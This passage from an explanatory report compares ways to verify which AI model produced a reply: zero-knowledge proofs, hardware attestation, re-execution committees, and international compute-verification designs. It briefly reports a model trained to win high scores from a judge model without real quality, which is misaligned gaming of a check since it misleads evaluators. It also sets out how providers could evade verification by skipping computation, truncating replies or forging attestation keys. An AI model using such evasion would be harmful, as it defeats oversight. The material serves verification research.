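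Sable has the same weakness on a larger scale. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model, and recommends Sable for open models. FlashProve masks the revealed values with random ones, so companies can use it for weights they want to keep secret. Zero knowledge in this sense does not hide prompts from the provider, which has to read them to run the model.

### How far the cost has fallen

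In 2024, a system called zkLLM proved inference for models with up to 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. Another, zkGPT, needed about 22 seconds on a CPU for GPT-2, a far smaller model from 2019. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described the best proofs as "thousands of times slower" than plain inference and infeasible for large models, citing zkLLM. Anchuri and colleagues also called the overhead prohibitive, so they designed the weaker path check described earlier.

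The results published later in 2026 are much better. Each row of this table describes proofs made on a single GPU.

| System and model | Tokens | GPU | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 seconds | 134.8 MiB | 19 seconds on one CPU core |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion weights), one request | 1,024 | H100 | About 59 seconds | 18.8 MB | 17 to 21 seconds on a CPU |
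| FlashProve, the same model, 24 requests together | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 221 to 226 seconds | 18.8 MB each | 17 to 21 seconds each |

The 59 seconds follow from the speed Razzaq gives for a single request, 17.41 tokens per second. In a batch of 24 requests, the speed rises to about 111 tokens per second, probably because the GPU can hold only part of the model at a time and has to load each part once for the whole batch.

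Solberg calculates that Sable needs 40 to 64 times less time per weight and token than zkLLM, though some of that gain must come from newer hardware. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only proof of Llama 4 Maverick before FlashProve took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve is about 900 times faster when it proves one request and about 5,700 times faster with a full batch.

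Part of FlashProve's speed comes from the model's design. Maverick is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the specialised sub-networks. About 17 billion of its 400 billion weights are active for each token, and the work of proving grows with the number of active weights. Solberg finds that FlashProve takes about as long per active weight and token as Sable does on Qwen2.5-32B, even though FlashProve also provides zero knowledge. On a mixture of experts, Sable is 6 to 11 times slower than FlashProve by the same measure.

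The ratios of proving time to inference time are harder to compare, because the two systems use different baselines. Solberg's figure of 41 to 50 compares Sable's proving time with the time Sable's own software takes to run the integer model. If that software is slower than a commercial service, the ratio understates how much longer proving takes than commercial inference. FlashProve's baseline is vLLM, a widely used inference program, running Maverick on eight H100s. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives a ratio of about 72 per GPU, rising to 94 at the heaviest load.

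Song describes that baseline as prefill, the same fast pass over existing text that committee members use to check a reply. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that prefill is three to five times faster than generation. If so, proving a reply could take roughly 15 to 25 times as much compute as writing it, rather than 72 times. At the published figure, a provider that proved every request would need about 72 GPUs for proofs for each GPU that did the original work.

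Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, at public GPU prices. That is trivial for a loan decision or a safety test, but proving a million ordinary chats would cost $64,000.

Two other results are harder to evaluate. In August 2026 the company Attestable announced 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100, at a sequence length of about 16,000 tokens. That is close to Sable's speed at that length, about 41 tokens per second. But noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that, as of August 12, outsiders could not rerun the benchmark and the company had not said which proof system it used, so nobody could assess its soundness. *DeepProve*, by Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), extends proofs to every token a model generates in a reply, which FlashProve does not do by default.

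### Delay and setup

A user can read the reply at once but must wait for the proof. With FlashProve, the wait would be about a minute for a proof made alone, or nearly four minutes in a full batch, and checking the proof would take another 17 seconds. This is too slow for decisions that a system must make within seconds. The delay matters little to an auditor, or to a software company that wants to show customers which model examined its code for vulnerabilities.

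Text length is a tighter limit. FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, including the prompt, while commercial models routinely process whole documents. Sable has handled 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds. At that length, about half of the work goes into attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones. The work for attention grows with the square of the length, so a sequence ten times longer would take much more than ten times as long.

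FlashProve's commitment takes about 39 minutes to compute and covers about 16 million requests, so it adds almost no computing time per request. Solberg gives the exact limit as 688,127 batches, after which the provider needs a new commitment to keep the weights hidden. A hiding commitment is different each time it is computed, even for the same weights, so users would need further proof that the model had not changed. Sable's commitment, which does not hide the weights, needs neither renewal nor this further proof.

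### Which parts of a reply a proof covers

A valid proof may not show that the committed model wrote the whole reply. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default checks a single token, the one the model rates most likely to follow the text in the window. The provider could have written the rest of that text with any model. Constantin describes a broader guarantee, in which FlashProve attaches to each reply a proof that the committed weights produced it.

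An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but the test is looser than requiring each token to be the model's first choice. This leaves a dishonest provider some freedom over the wording, and Solberg does not say how much.

FlashProve also does not check random sampling. In the earlier example, where the random number selects "Sydney", FlashProve's default test would accept only the more likely "Canberra", so it could not certify the reply that an honest provider sent. Sable derives the random seed from a value the client supplies and also proves the selection, so it could certify "Sydney".

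A proof also needs to cover where the reply ends. If a model writes "Take two tablets, but never with alcohol" and the provider cuts the sentence after "tablets", the model still chose every remaining token, so FlashProve would accept the shortened reply as complete. Sable's proof also covers the stopping rule, so the same cut would make it fail.

Some re-execution schemes let a provider write the text with a cheap model and merely process it afterwards with the advertised one. A proof that covers every token exactly closes this gap. The provider can still draft text with a cheap model, but the proof succeeds only if the advertised model would have chosen the same words. Song considers such drafting legitimate, since many services already use it to speed up inference. A proof shows that the provider holds a correct computation, but it doesn't show when or on which machine the computation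 ran.

### The model in the proof is not quite the model in use

The integer model behaves differently from the one it replaces. On ordinary text, Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the standard 16-bit version on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, is 8.3% higher. FlashProve's version of Maverick disagrees with the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another.

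Small differences like these add up over a reply. If two models independently agreed on each token 93.2% of the time, they would write the same 50 tokens only about 3% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because a model usually predicts the next word with more confidence in its own text than in someone else's. Even so, a provider that wants to prove its replies with the integer model has to serve that model instead of the ordinary one.

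The effect on answer quality seems modest. For two newer Qwen models, Solberg found that the integer versions scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, which has exam questions on many subjects, and within 1.7 on GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems. FlashProve includes no comparable test of task performance. An evaluator who tested the 16-bit model for dangerous behaviour would have to repeat the tests on the integer version, because that is the model users would receive.

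Song raises a subtler objection to letting a provider keep serving the ordinary model and prove only the replies on which the two versions agree. Whether they agree depends on the model's hidden activations, so each missing proof would reveal a little about those activations. Over many requests, these leaks would defeat the zero-knowledge property.

### Proving random samples of the real computation

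FlashProve-Next, Song's own proposal, avoids the integer model. Despite its name, it is the work of an independent researcher, not Anthropic. The provider runs its normal software and number formats, while added code records the inputs and outputs of each block of the computation. Once the reply is finished, the provider commits to this record, and a hash selects some of the blocks at random. The proof recalculates each selected block from its recorded inputs and checks that the result differs from the recorded output by no more than rounding could explain. Because each check starts from recorded values, rounding differences do not build up from one block to the next.

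Random samples can miss an error. If a share σ of the computation is bad, k samples all miss it with probability

(1 − σ)^k

Song assumes that a provider may make up to 2^64 attempts and requires the provider's overall chance of success to stay below 2^−40. At σ = 0.5 this takes 105 samples, since 2^64 × 0.5^105 = 2^−41. The design draws that many from each of three separate pools, for a total of 315. Lowering σ to 0.1 raises the total to 2,073, and the proof then takes about 6.6 times as much computation.

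With the default setting, a provider could therefore skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply. Song defends this by arguing that the common ways of saving money affect more than half. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes every block wrong. In Song's tests, storing all the weights in a coarser format put 68% of the computation outside the tolerance, and 100% under a stricter rule that also counts the blocks feeding into a bad one.

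The argument fails for a provider that wants to falsify a particular answer and does not care about saving money. Changing "reject" to "approve" in a 500-token report alters 0.2% of its tokens. A proof that examined 105 randomly chosen tokens would include the altered one about 19% of the time, and the provider could discard any proof that included it and make another. Song acknowledges that the design does not guarantee detection of such small changes.

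A provider could also skip some of the computation and stay within the tolerance. At 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, it could omit 34% to 55% of the computation by ignoring earlier tokens that have very little influence. If the proof records an additional value, that range falls to 19% to 37%. A more elaborate method, setting the earlier text to zero partway through the model, could save about 70% of the work of reading and storing that text. Nobody has measured how this would affect the answers.

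FlashProve-Next is at an early stage. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds on one GPU, with a weaker security setting than the one above, and Song has not yet shown that this faster version is zero-knowledge. A separate test on a model with 30 billion weights took 1.49 seconds, but it covered only one part of the design and left the sampled weights public. Sampling should help most with large models, where the selected blocks are a small part of the whole, but the published tests do not yet include a complete proof at that scale.

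### Software, weights and truth

A program can contain errors even when the mathematics behind it is correct. Anthropic's AI model Claude helped build FlashProve, and Constantin reports that the team wrote the main security guarantees as proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument, because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. The proofs cover the protocol's soundness and zero knowledge.

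Formal verification does not cover all the code that FlashProve runs. FlashProve has a slow checker written in Lean and a fast one in C++ for everyday use. The two agreed on every test proof, but Pogorelec notes that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so someone still has to compare them by hand. The program that generates the proofs has not been formally verified. A bug in it should not make a correct checker accept a false statement, but it could leak the model's weights.

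A commitment also fixes whatever file the provider chose, so a provider could commit to a large model that performs no better than a small one, and every proof would still be valid. If the weights are secret, users need someone they trust to have tested the committed version. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes proving that the deployed model is the one that was tested as a practical early use of proofs, and notes that this would also help developers because it could reveal an insider who had tampered with a deployed model.

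Like an attestation, a valid proof does not show that the answer is true.

As of November 2026 there were no plans to deploy FlashProve at Anthropic or any other lab, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress".

### The four kinds of certificate compared

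The costs in this table are relative to running the model once without any certificate.

| | Attestation | Committee that re-runs the model | Committee of different models | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it can show | Which program and weights produced the reply | That the claimed model gives this reply | That most members judge the answer acceptable | That the committed model gives this reply, or the part of it that the proof covers |
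| What the user must trust | The chip maker, the published software and everyone with physical access | That enough members are honest and do the work | That the members judge well and make different mistakes | The cryptographic assumptions and the checking program |
| What a break looks like | Someone extracts a key and signs false reports that pass every check | Members collude, or approve without checking | One false claim or hidden instruction convinces most members | A flaw in the protocol or checker lets people prove false statements |
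| Does an old certificate stay valid? | Not if the key may have leaked before the certificate was made | Yes, unless members turn out to have colluded; anyone with the weights and the original request can check again | As a record of the members' opinion, which later evidence may contradict | Yes, unless someone finds such a flaw |
| Who sees the weights | The protected program; the owner can keep them from the host | Usually every member | Nobody outside the provider | Only the provider if the proof is zero-knowledge; otherwise repeated proofs leak them |
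| Who sees the prompt | The protected program; encryption can keep it from the provider | Every member, unless they use protected hardware | Every member | The provider, and usually anyone who checks the proof |
| Delay | About two seconds to start a session, then very little | One pass over the reply and a vote, plus any period for challenges | The time the members take to answer, plus any appeals | One to four minutes for about 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, plus about 20 seconds to check |
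| Extra cost | Usually a few percent | From about 1% to a full run for each member | About one model call for each member, and more if the answer has to be regenerated | About 40 to 95 times |

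## Does combining hardware, committees and proofs remove the weaknesses of each?

Combining methods makes a false certificate less likely, but only to the extent that the methods fail for different reasons. The rule for accepting a result also matters, because a cheating provider has to defeat every check if the user requires all of them to pass, but only the weakest if any one is enough.

### Chips from several makers

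A service could run each request on both an Intel machine and an AMD machine, and the user could accept the reply only if both machines signed it. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking each system. If the two breaks are independent, the attacker has a 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, chance of breaking both.

Now suppose that a fifth of each system's failures come from one cause that breaks both at once. With p = 5% for each system's failure rate and c = 1% for the shared cause, the chance that both fail is

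c + (p − c)² / (1 − c) = 0.01 + 0.04² / 0.99 = 1.2%

The first term is the chance of a failure from the shared cause, and the second is the chance that both systems fail for separate reasons. The result is nearly five times the figure for independent systems, and adding a third maker barely reduces it.

| Makers that must all sign | All fail, no shared cause | All fail, a fifth of failures shared |
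|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.16% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.01% |

Intel's and AMD's server processors share such a cause because both encrypt memory deterministically, which TEE.fail exploited. A provider that owns one server of each kind can therefore attach the same type of device to both. On AMD's chips, the attack recovered only a signing key from inside a virtual machine, but servers sign replies with that kind of key. Both servers would probably also use NVIDIA GPUs, so a flaw in the GPU's firmware would affect both.

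Using hardware from a second maker does help against flaws specific to one design. For example, the root secret that Shen and Qin extracted from AMD's Milan processors is useless against an Intel machine. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *TeeDAO* that most known attacks exploit such flaws. They cite the messaging service Signal, whose key-recovery system splits each user's secret among Intel, AMD and Amazon hardware at different cloud companies. Using different companies probably matters as much as using different chips, because no single company has physical access to all the machines. An AI provider that kept both makers' servers in one building would gain much less.

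TeeDAO manages a committee of servers with different kinds of protected hardware. It holds secret keys in shares, as in the threshold signatures described earlier, and removes a server once the manufacturer revokes its hardware. It also refreshes the shares periodically. For example, suppose the secret is 7 and the shares are points on the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. Member 1 holds 10 and member 2 holds 13, which together give the secret, since 2 × 10 − 13 = 7. To refresh the shares, the members add a random line through zero, say 5x. They now hold 15 and 23, and 2 × 15 − 23 is still 7. A thief who stole the 10 before the refresh and the 23 after it would get 2 × 10 − 23 = −3, so an attacker has to break into enough machines between refreshes.

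TeeDAO has 3t + 1 servers and tolerates the failure of t. It assumes that each kind of hardware needs its own exploit. Xu and colleagues built their prototype on Intel SGX, Intel TDX and Hygon CSV, but TEE.fail worked against both Intel systems. Even three unrelated kinds would not be enough, because at least one kind would have more than t servers, and an exploit that worked on all of them would exceed the limit. Surviving such an exploit takes at least four kinds. Xu and colleagues count each version of a chip separately, which helps only if exploits do not carry over between versions, and TEE.fail worked on three generations of Intel's Xeon. TeeDAO protects stored secrets rather than AI outputs, but the same calculation would apply to a committee that certified outputs with a shared signing key.

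### A trusted processor that checks an untrusted GPU

Another design puts a mathematical check inside protected hardware. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) describes VeriAttn, in which an ordinary GPU does the heavy arithmetic and a program in a protected environment on the processor verifies every result before accepting it. The GPU needs no confidential mode, so the user does not have to trust the GPU's maker.

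VeriAttn's mathematical check relies on random numbers that never leave the protected environment. As with Freivalds' method, a provider that knew these numbers could choose errors that pass the check. An attacker who can read the processor's protected memory could therefore defeat both the hardware protection and the check. VeriAttn assumes that nobody can read this memory. It reduces the number of parts that the user must trust, but adds no second defence if the processor's protection fails.

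### Several versions of the software

A bug in the inference software can do as much damage as a broken chip. Attestation doesn't reveal a bug that is already in the approved program, because the measurement still matches. *MVTEE* (Qin and Gu, 2025) reports that TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, has had over 140 overflow and memory-corruption flaws since 2019. The paper's system runs different software versions of one model side by side and compares the results.

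1. A tool cuts the model at random into blocks of roughly equal size. Each cut becomes a checkpoint.
2. For each block, the tool builds variants that do the same calculation with different software. One might use another mathematics library, and another might include extra security checks.
3. A monitor program starts in its own protected environment, and the model's owner verifies its attestation. The monitor then verifies the environment of each variant and sends it the key to its encrypted files.
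4. The monitor gives every variant of a block the same input and compares their outputs, allowing for small rounding differences.
5. By default, the computation continues only if all variants agree. A faster mode continues once a majority agree, and reacts at the next checkpoint if a late result differs.

Running variants that use different libraries can expose attacks such as FrameFlip, which flips particular bits in OpenBLAS, a library for matrix arithmetic. A variant that uses another library still computes the right result, so the monitor detects a mismatch.

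Qin and Gu tested MVTEE's speed on seven image-recognition networks, using Intel processors without GPUs. They cut each network into five blocks. Running three variants of one block reduced throughput by 16% to 56%, and running three variants of three blocks reduced it by 39% to 64%. When different blocks worked on different batches at the same time, throughput with three protected blocks ranged from 14.5% below to 10.8% above the original network's. This comparison favours MVTEE, because the original network processed one batch at a time. Qin and Gu leave language models, which are much larger, to future work.

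The system assumes the monitor has no bugs, and it does not address side channels. All the variants contain the same weights, so they would agree on a wrong answer or a planted backdoor. The prototype supports only Intel's protected environments, so one physical attack could break every variant and the monitor too.

As a partial remedy, Qin and Gu suggest running the monitor on the older form of SGX, which checks the integrity of its memory. The monitor is small enough to run there, but the variants would still need the larger, weaker environments. An attacker who controlled all the variants could make them agree on a false result.

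### A hardware certificate at once, disputes and proofs later

Hardware certificates are fast, but someone with a stolen key can forge them. Re-execution and proofs catch such forgeries but take longer. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes using these methods in sequence. The design, from the company DGrid AI, is meant for AI services on a blockchain.

1. The provider runs the model in protected hardware, which signs hashes of the question and the reply together with a nonce. The user checks the signature and can act on the reply after about half a second.
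2. The provider publishes the signed reply. For each batch of replies, a random draw with a probability of about 1% decides whether the provider must produce a zero-knowledge proof for one of them.
3. For a fixed period, which is typically seven days in similar systems, anyone can re-run a request and dispute the reply. As in refereed delegation, the two sides then narrow their disagreement down to one operation, which a program on the blockchain repeats. A provider that loses forfeits its deposit.

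A provider with a stolen attestation key could forge the signature in step 1, but re-running the request in step 3 would still expose a false reply. Chan and colleagues write the chance of catching it as

P = 1 − (1 − ρ)(1 − w)

where ρ is the chance of a random proof and w the chance that some volunteer re-runs the request and disputes the result. With ρ at 1% and w at 50%, P is 50.5%. If nobody re-runs anything, it is 1%. Nearly all the protection therefore comes from the volunteers, and the argument that cheating loses money assumes that w is close to 1. Even the 1% is too high for any particular reply, because the draw selects a single reply from a whole batch. In a batch of 100, each reply has a 1 in 10,000 chance of needing a proof.

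The layers also conflict. Users encrypt their prompts so that only the protected program can read them, but a volunteer needs the prompt to re-run the request, and Chan and colleagues do not explain how the volunteer would get it. The signed data does not include a hash of the model's weights, so the design identifies the model only if the measured program cannot load a different one.

The paper's simulations gave an average delay of 0.8 seconds and a cost of 7 cents per request, but both figures seem to leave out the random proofs. The paper also reports that a proof takes more than 1,200 seconds to produce and costs $45 to verify on the blockchain. Proving 1% of replies would add an average of about 12 seconds and 45 cents per request. Proofs have become much faster since then. At FlashProve's speed of about a minute for a short request, the added delay would average 0.6 seconds.

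Users get the full protection only if they wait. Someone who makes a payment within the first second relies on the hardware alone, and a successful dispute a week later may punish the provider without recovering the money. Chan and colleagues suggest always requiring a proof for a $1,000 automated trade.

Methods can also be combined to check different claims. In one experiment, Chan and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights to score highly with a judge model. The judge gave it an average score of 0.89 and gave an honest model with 70 billion weights 0.91, but human evaluators gave them 0.52 and 0.88. A service that relied on this judge would have accepted the smaller model as a substitute, which attestation could have exposed. A user who wants evidence of both provenance and quality needs both attestation and a judge.

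### Rival states that trust no common chip

Attestation is least convincing between hostile governments, because one would have to trust chips that its rival may have designed, built or altered. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers today's protected hardware probably good enough for commercial models but warns against relying on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that attestations from inside a data centre controlled by such an adversary are unlikely to be enough on their own. Inspecting the chips does not solve the problem. Researchers have shown that changing only the pattern of impurities in a chip's silicon can sabotage it, and such a change is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

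That example comes from Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The draft proposes a system in which the two sides of an agreement never have to trust the same processor. Suppose two states agree to run only approved models and never to use them for certain purposes. One state hosts a data centre, and the other wants to check that it complies.

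1. Glass splitters copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of a few hundred AI chips. Network taps, which are simple devices without changeable software, hash the copy and send only the hashes to both states.
2. The host keeps the data behind the hashes. It also records what each stretch of traffic contained, along with the batch sizes, software versions and other details needed to repeat the computation exactly.
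3. Later, the inspecting state picks hashes at random. The host must supply the matching data to an isolated room, normally in the same building.
4. The room holds at least three small computer clusters from separate supply chains. The host trusts one, the inspecting state another and a third party the last. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, re-runs the model and screens the output for forbidden uses.
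5. If the clusters agree, a short verdict leaves the room over a link that both states can observe.

Each cluster can do the heavy computation on fast, untrusted chips. A small trusted computer sends the chips the input but withholds the host's claimed output, so compromised chips cannot copy it.

The clusters' diversity works differently from that of an Intel and AMD pair. No verdict leaves the room unless all the clusters agree, so a false verdict of compliance is possible only if the inspecting state's own cluster fails. Apart from shared components such as the splitters, each state has to trust only the cluster it chose. A splitter can be as simple as two fused glass fibres, which either side can examine under a microscope.

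The draft proposes cryptographic proofs as a fallback. They would make the isolated room unnecessary, because no machine belonging to the inspecting state would need to handle secret data. Checking only a random sample of requests would reduce the computation needed. If n random checks find no violation, the inspecting state can be 95% confident that the share of violations is below about 3/n, however many requests the data centre handles.

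Cankaya gives the example of 200,000 GPUs that answer 17 billion requests a day. With zkLLM, the proof system from 2024, 100 additional GPUs could prove about 11,000 requests a day, and finding no violations among them would rule out a violation rate above 0.028%. At FlashProve's published batch speed, a single H100 could prove about 9,000 requests a day, although they would have to be shorter. The computation needed for proofs may therefore no longer be the main obstacle. A proof would also have to reproduce the rounding in the data centre's ordinary inference, which the draft describes as an open problem.

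### An adversary who must stay undetected

A violation rate just under 0.028% would still allow nearly 5 million forbidden requests a day. But a state that wants to remain in the agreement while breaking it has to escape detection every day. If it hides one forbidden request among every 100,000, or 170,000 a day, then 11,000 random checks a day would have about a 10% chance of catching it on the first day and a 96% chance within a month.

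An openly hostile attacker can simply try again after each failure, whereas a covert one loses everything the first time it is caught. The draft takes this idea from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, for whom cheating does not pay if

probability of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

Defenders can add imperfect layers until an attack is too risky, rather than perfecting any one layer. Cankaya acknowledges that a state could build a replica of the system and practise against it in secret, but the state would still need a method that worked against every layer on every attempt.

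The calculation assumes that each check will detect any violation it examines. This is reasonable for an unapproved model, since re-running the approved one would give a different result. Forbidden uses are harder to detect. The draft suggests using AI inspectors to read the outputs, but leaves open whether they can resist hidden instructions.

### False alarms and physical security

A check can fail because the host cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit, or the checking software made a mistake, and the failure alone doesn't show which. If one check in 1,000 failed for an innocent reason, 11,000 checks a day would produce about 11 false alarms. If states got used to excusing them, a cheat could easily pass off a real violation as another error, but treating every false alarm as a violation would soon end the agreement.

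Cankaya proposes extensive testing to learn what normally causes false alarms. The host would then follow an agreed procedure, disclosing more and more until investigators find either an error or malice. The draft does not work out that procedure, partly because it is a political question. Faults can also leak secrets, since the inspecting state's device could fail on purpose to send one bit of information, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

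The taps record only what passes through them, and a host might try to get data past them by radio, sound or the power lines. Cankaya thinks limiting these hidden channels to less than a few kilobits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them. The standard has to be stricter in the isolated room, because the inspecting state's own machines handle model weights and customers' data there, and even a few leaked bits could matter.

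The whole system also depends on guards, cameras and inspections of the wiring. According to the draft, complete protection against tampering by a highly capable state is unlikely to be possible in the near future, "if ever". The draft also describes its account of the threats as "under-developed". The design is meant for others to criticise, and nobody has yet built the complete system and tested it against attacks.

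### Adding people to the machines

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) spread the risk across six layers: security features in the AI chips, network taps, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They designed each layer so that a full version could verify compliance by itself.

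The three layers that rely on people are especially valuable by the arithmetic at the start of this section, because an engineer can report a secret project whether or not any chip works properly. States could also introduce these layers with little preparation. It is unclear how well the layers would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

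Baker and colleagues disagree with Cankaya about trusted hardware. They keep the chips' own security features as one layer because nothing else gives such a direct view of what a chip computes. But they describe the security problems as severe and unsolved, and estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. Cankaya wants researchers to give very low priority to making processors that two rival states can both trust.

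The proposals also differ on the monitoring devices. Baker and colleagues would have the states vet a common open design, watch its manufacture and take random samples apart. Cankaya would let each side build its own devices and compare the outputs. Harack suggests that both states oversee a neutral data centre, to which the host later brings its records for checking. This would require sensitive data to leave the host's building, which Cankaya's main design avoids.

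Taps cannot monitor a data centre that nobody has declared. To address this gap, Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of AI chips from the factory to their destruction, supported by intelligence work and whistleblowers. They expect that states could circumvent the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published in late November. They treat oversight, proofs and infrastructure monitoring as complementary, and say that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing.

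### Anthropic's prototype

A company can more easily check its own systems, and at least one has begun to. In an update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap on October 19, 2026, Anthropic reported a prototype that works on its production inference and tests whether a particular set of weights produced the outputs. While developing it, the company began signing all of its internal token traffic, the text that passes between its machines. The signatures have revealed one fault, which Anthropic describes as extremely rare and benign.

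The update also renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification". Anthropic explained that the old name suggested too narrow an approach, since its aim is high assurance in the integrity of the token stream and there are several ways to achieve this.

The roadmap does not explain how the prototype checks the weights or how often it would miss a substitution. The method is probably not FlashProve, which Anthropic had no plans to deploy. Signing alone would not be enough, because an intruder who controls a machine can make it sign anything. Detecting one benign fault shows that the signatures can catch a real discrepancy in normal operation, but it is little evidence of how they would perform against someone trying to avoid them. Anthropic runs both the servers and the checks, so the prototype gives outsiders no evidence that they can verify themselves.

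### Which method suits whom

A paying customer of a closed model has few options. Song notes that re-running a request requires the weights, the full prompt and the random seed, and a customer never has all three. Refereed delegation needs a second, honestly run copy of the model, which a closed provider does not share. That leaves attestation and proofs. Attestation adds little enough overhead for everyday use, and is most convincing when an outside cloud company holds the servers. A proof is worth a few minutes' wait for a single high-stakes decision, if the provider offers one and the text is short enough. Customers of open models can also pay someone to re-run a random sample of their requests. Anyone who mainly wants to know whether an answer is right is better off asking several different models, preferably ones of similar strength.

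An auditor usually has more time than a customer and can demand more access. If the company has committed to its records in advance, the auditor can choose requests at random and have them re-run or proved, and the delay does little harm. During the tests, protected hardware can hide the company's weights from the auditor and the auditor's questions from the company. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated this, and Harack believes that others could use it at scale now. The auditor then needs evidence that customers receive the version that passed the tests. Attestations from the company's own data centre are weak evidence, since the company could extract the keys.

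A laboratory guarding against its own staff or intruders already has the weights, the prompts and the right hardware, so re-running random samples is the natural choice. It does not need a zero-knowledge proof to hide the weights, because the checker is allowed to see them. Signed traffic helps show where a change occurred. The checks need their own machines and administrators, because an insider who can alter both the model and the checker can make their outputs match. Attestation is more useful here than against a dishonest company, since few insiders can open a server unnoticed.

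A treaty partner should assume that the other side controls its own buildings and companies, and possibly its chip supply. The partner therefore needs its own machines for re-running samples, guards around the equipment, and information that does not pass through the data centre. Proofs could replace the shared room once they can reproduce ordinary inference exactly. Whistleblower programmes and intelligence work could begin before any of the new devices exist.
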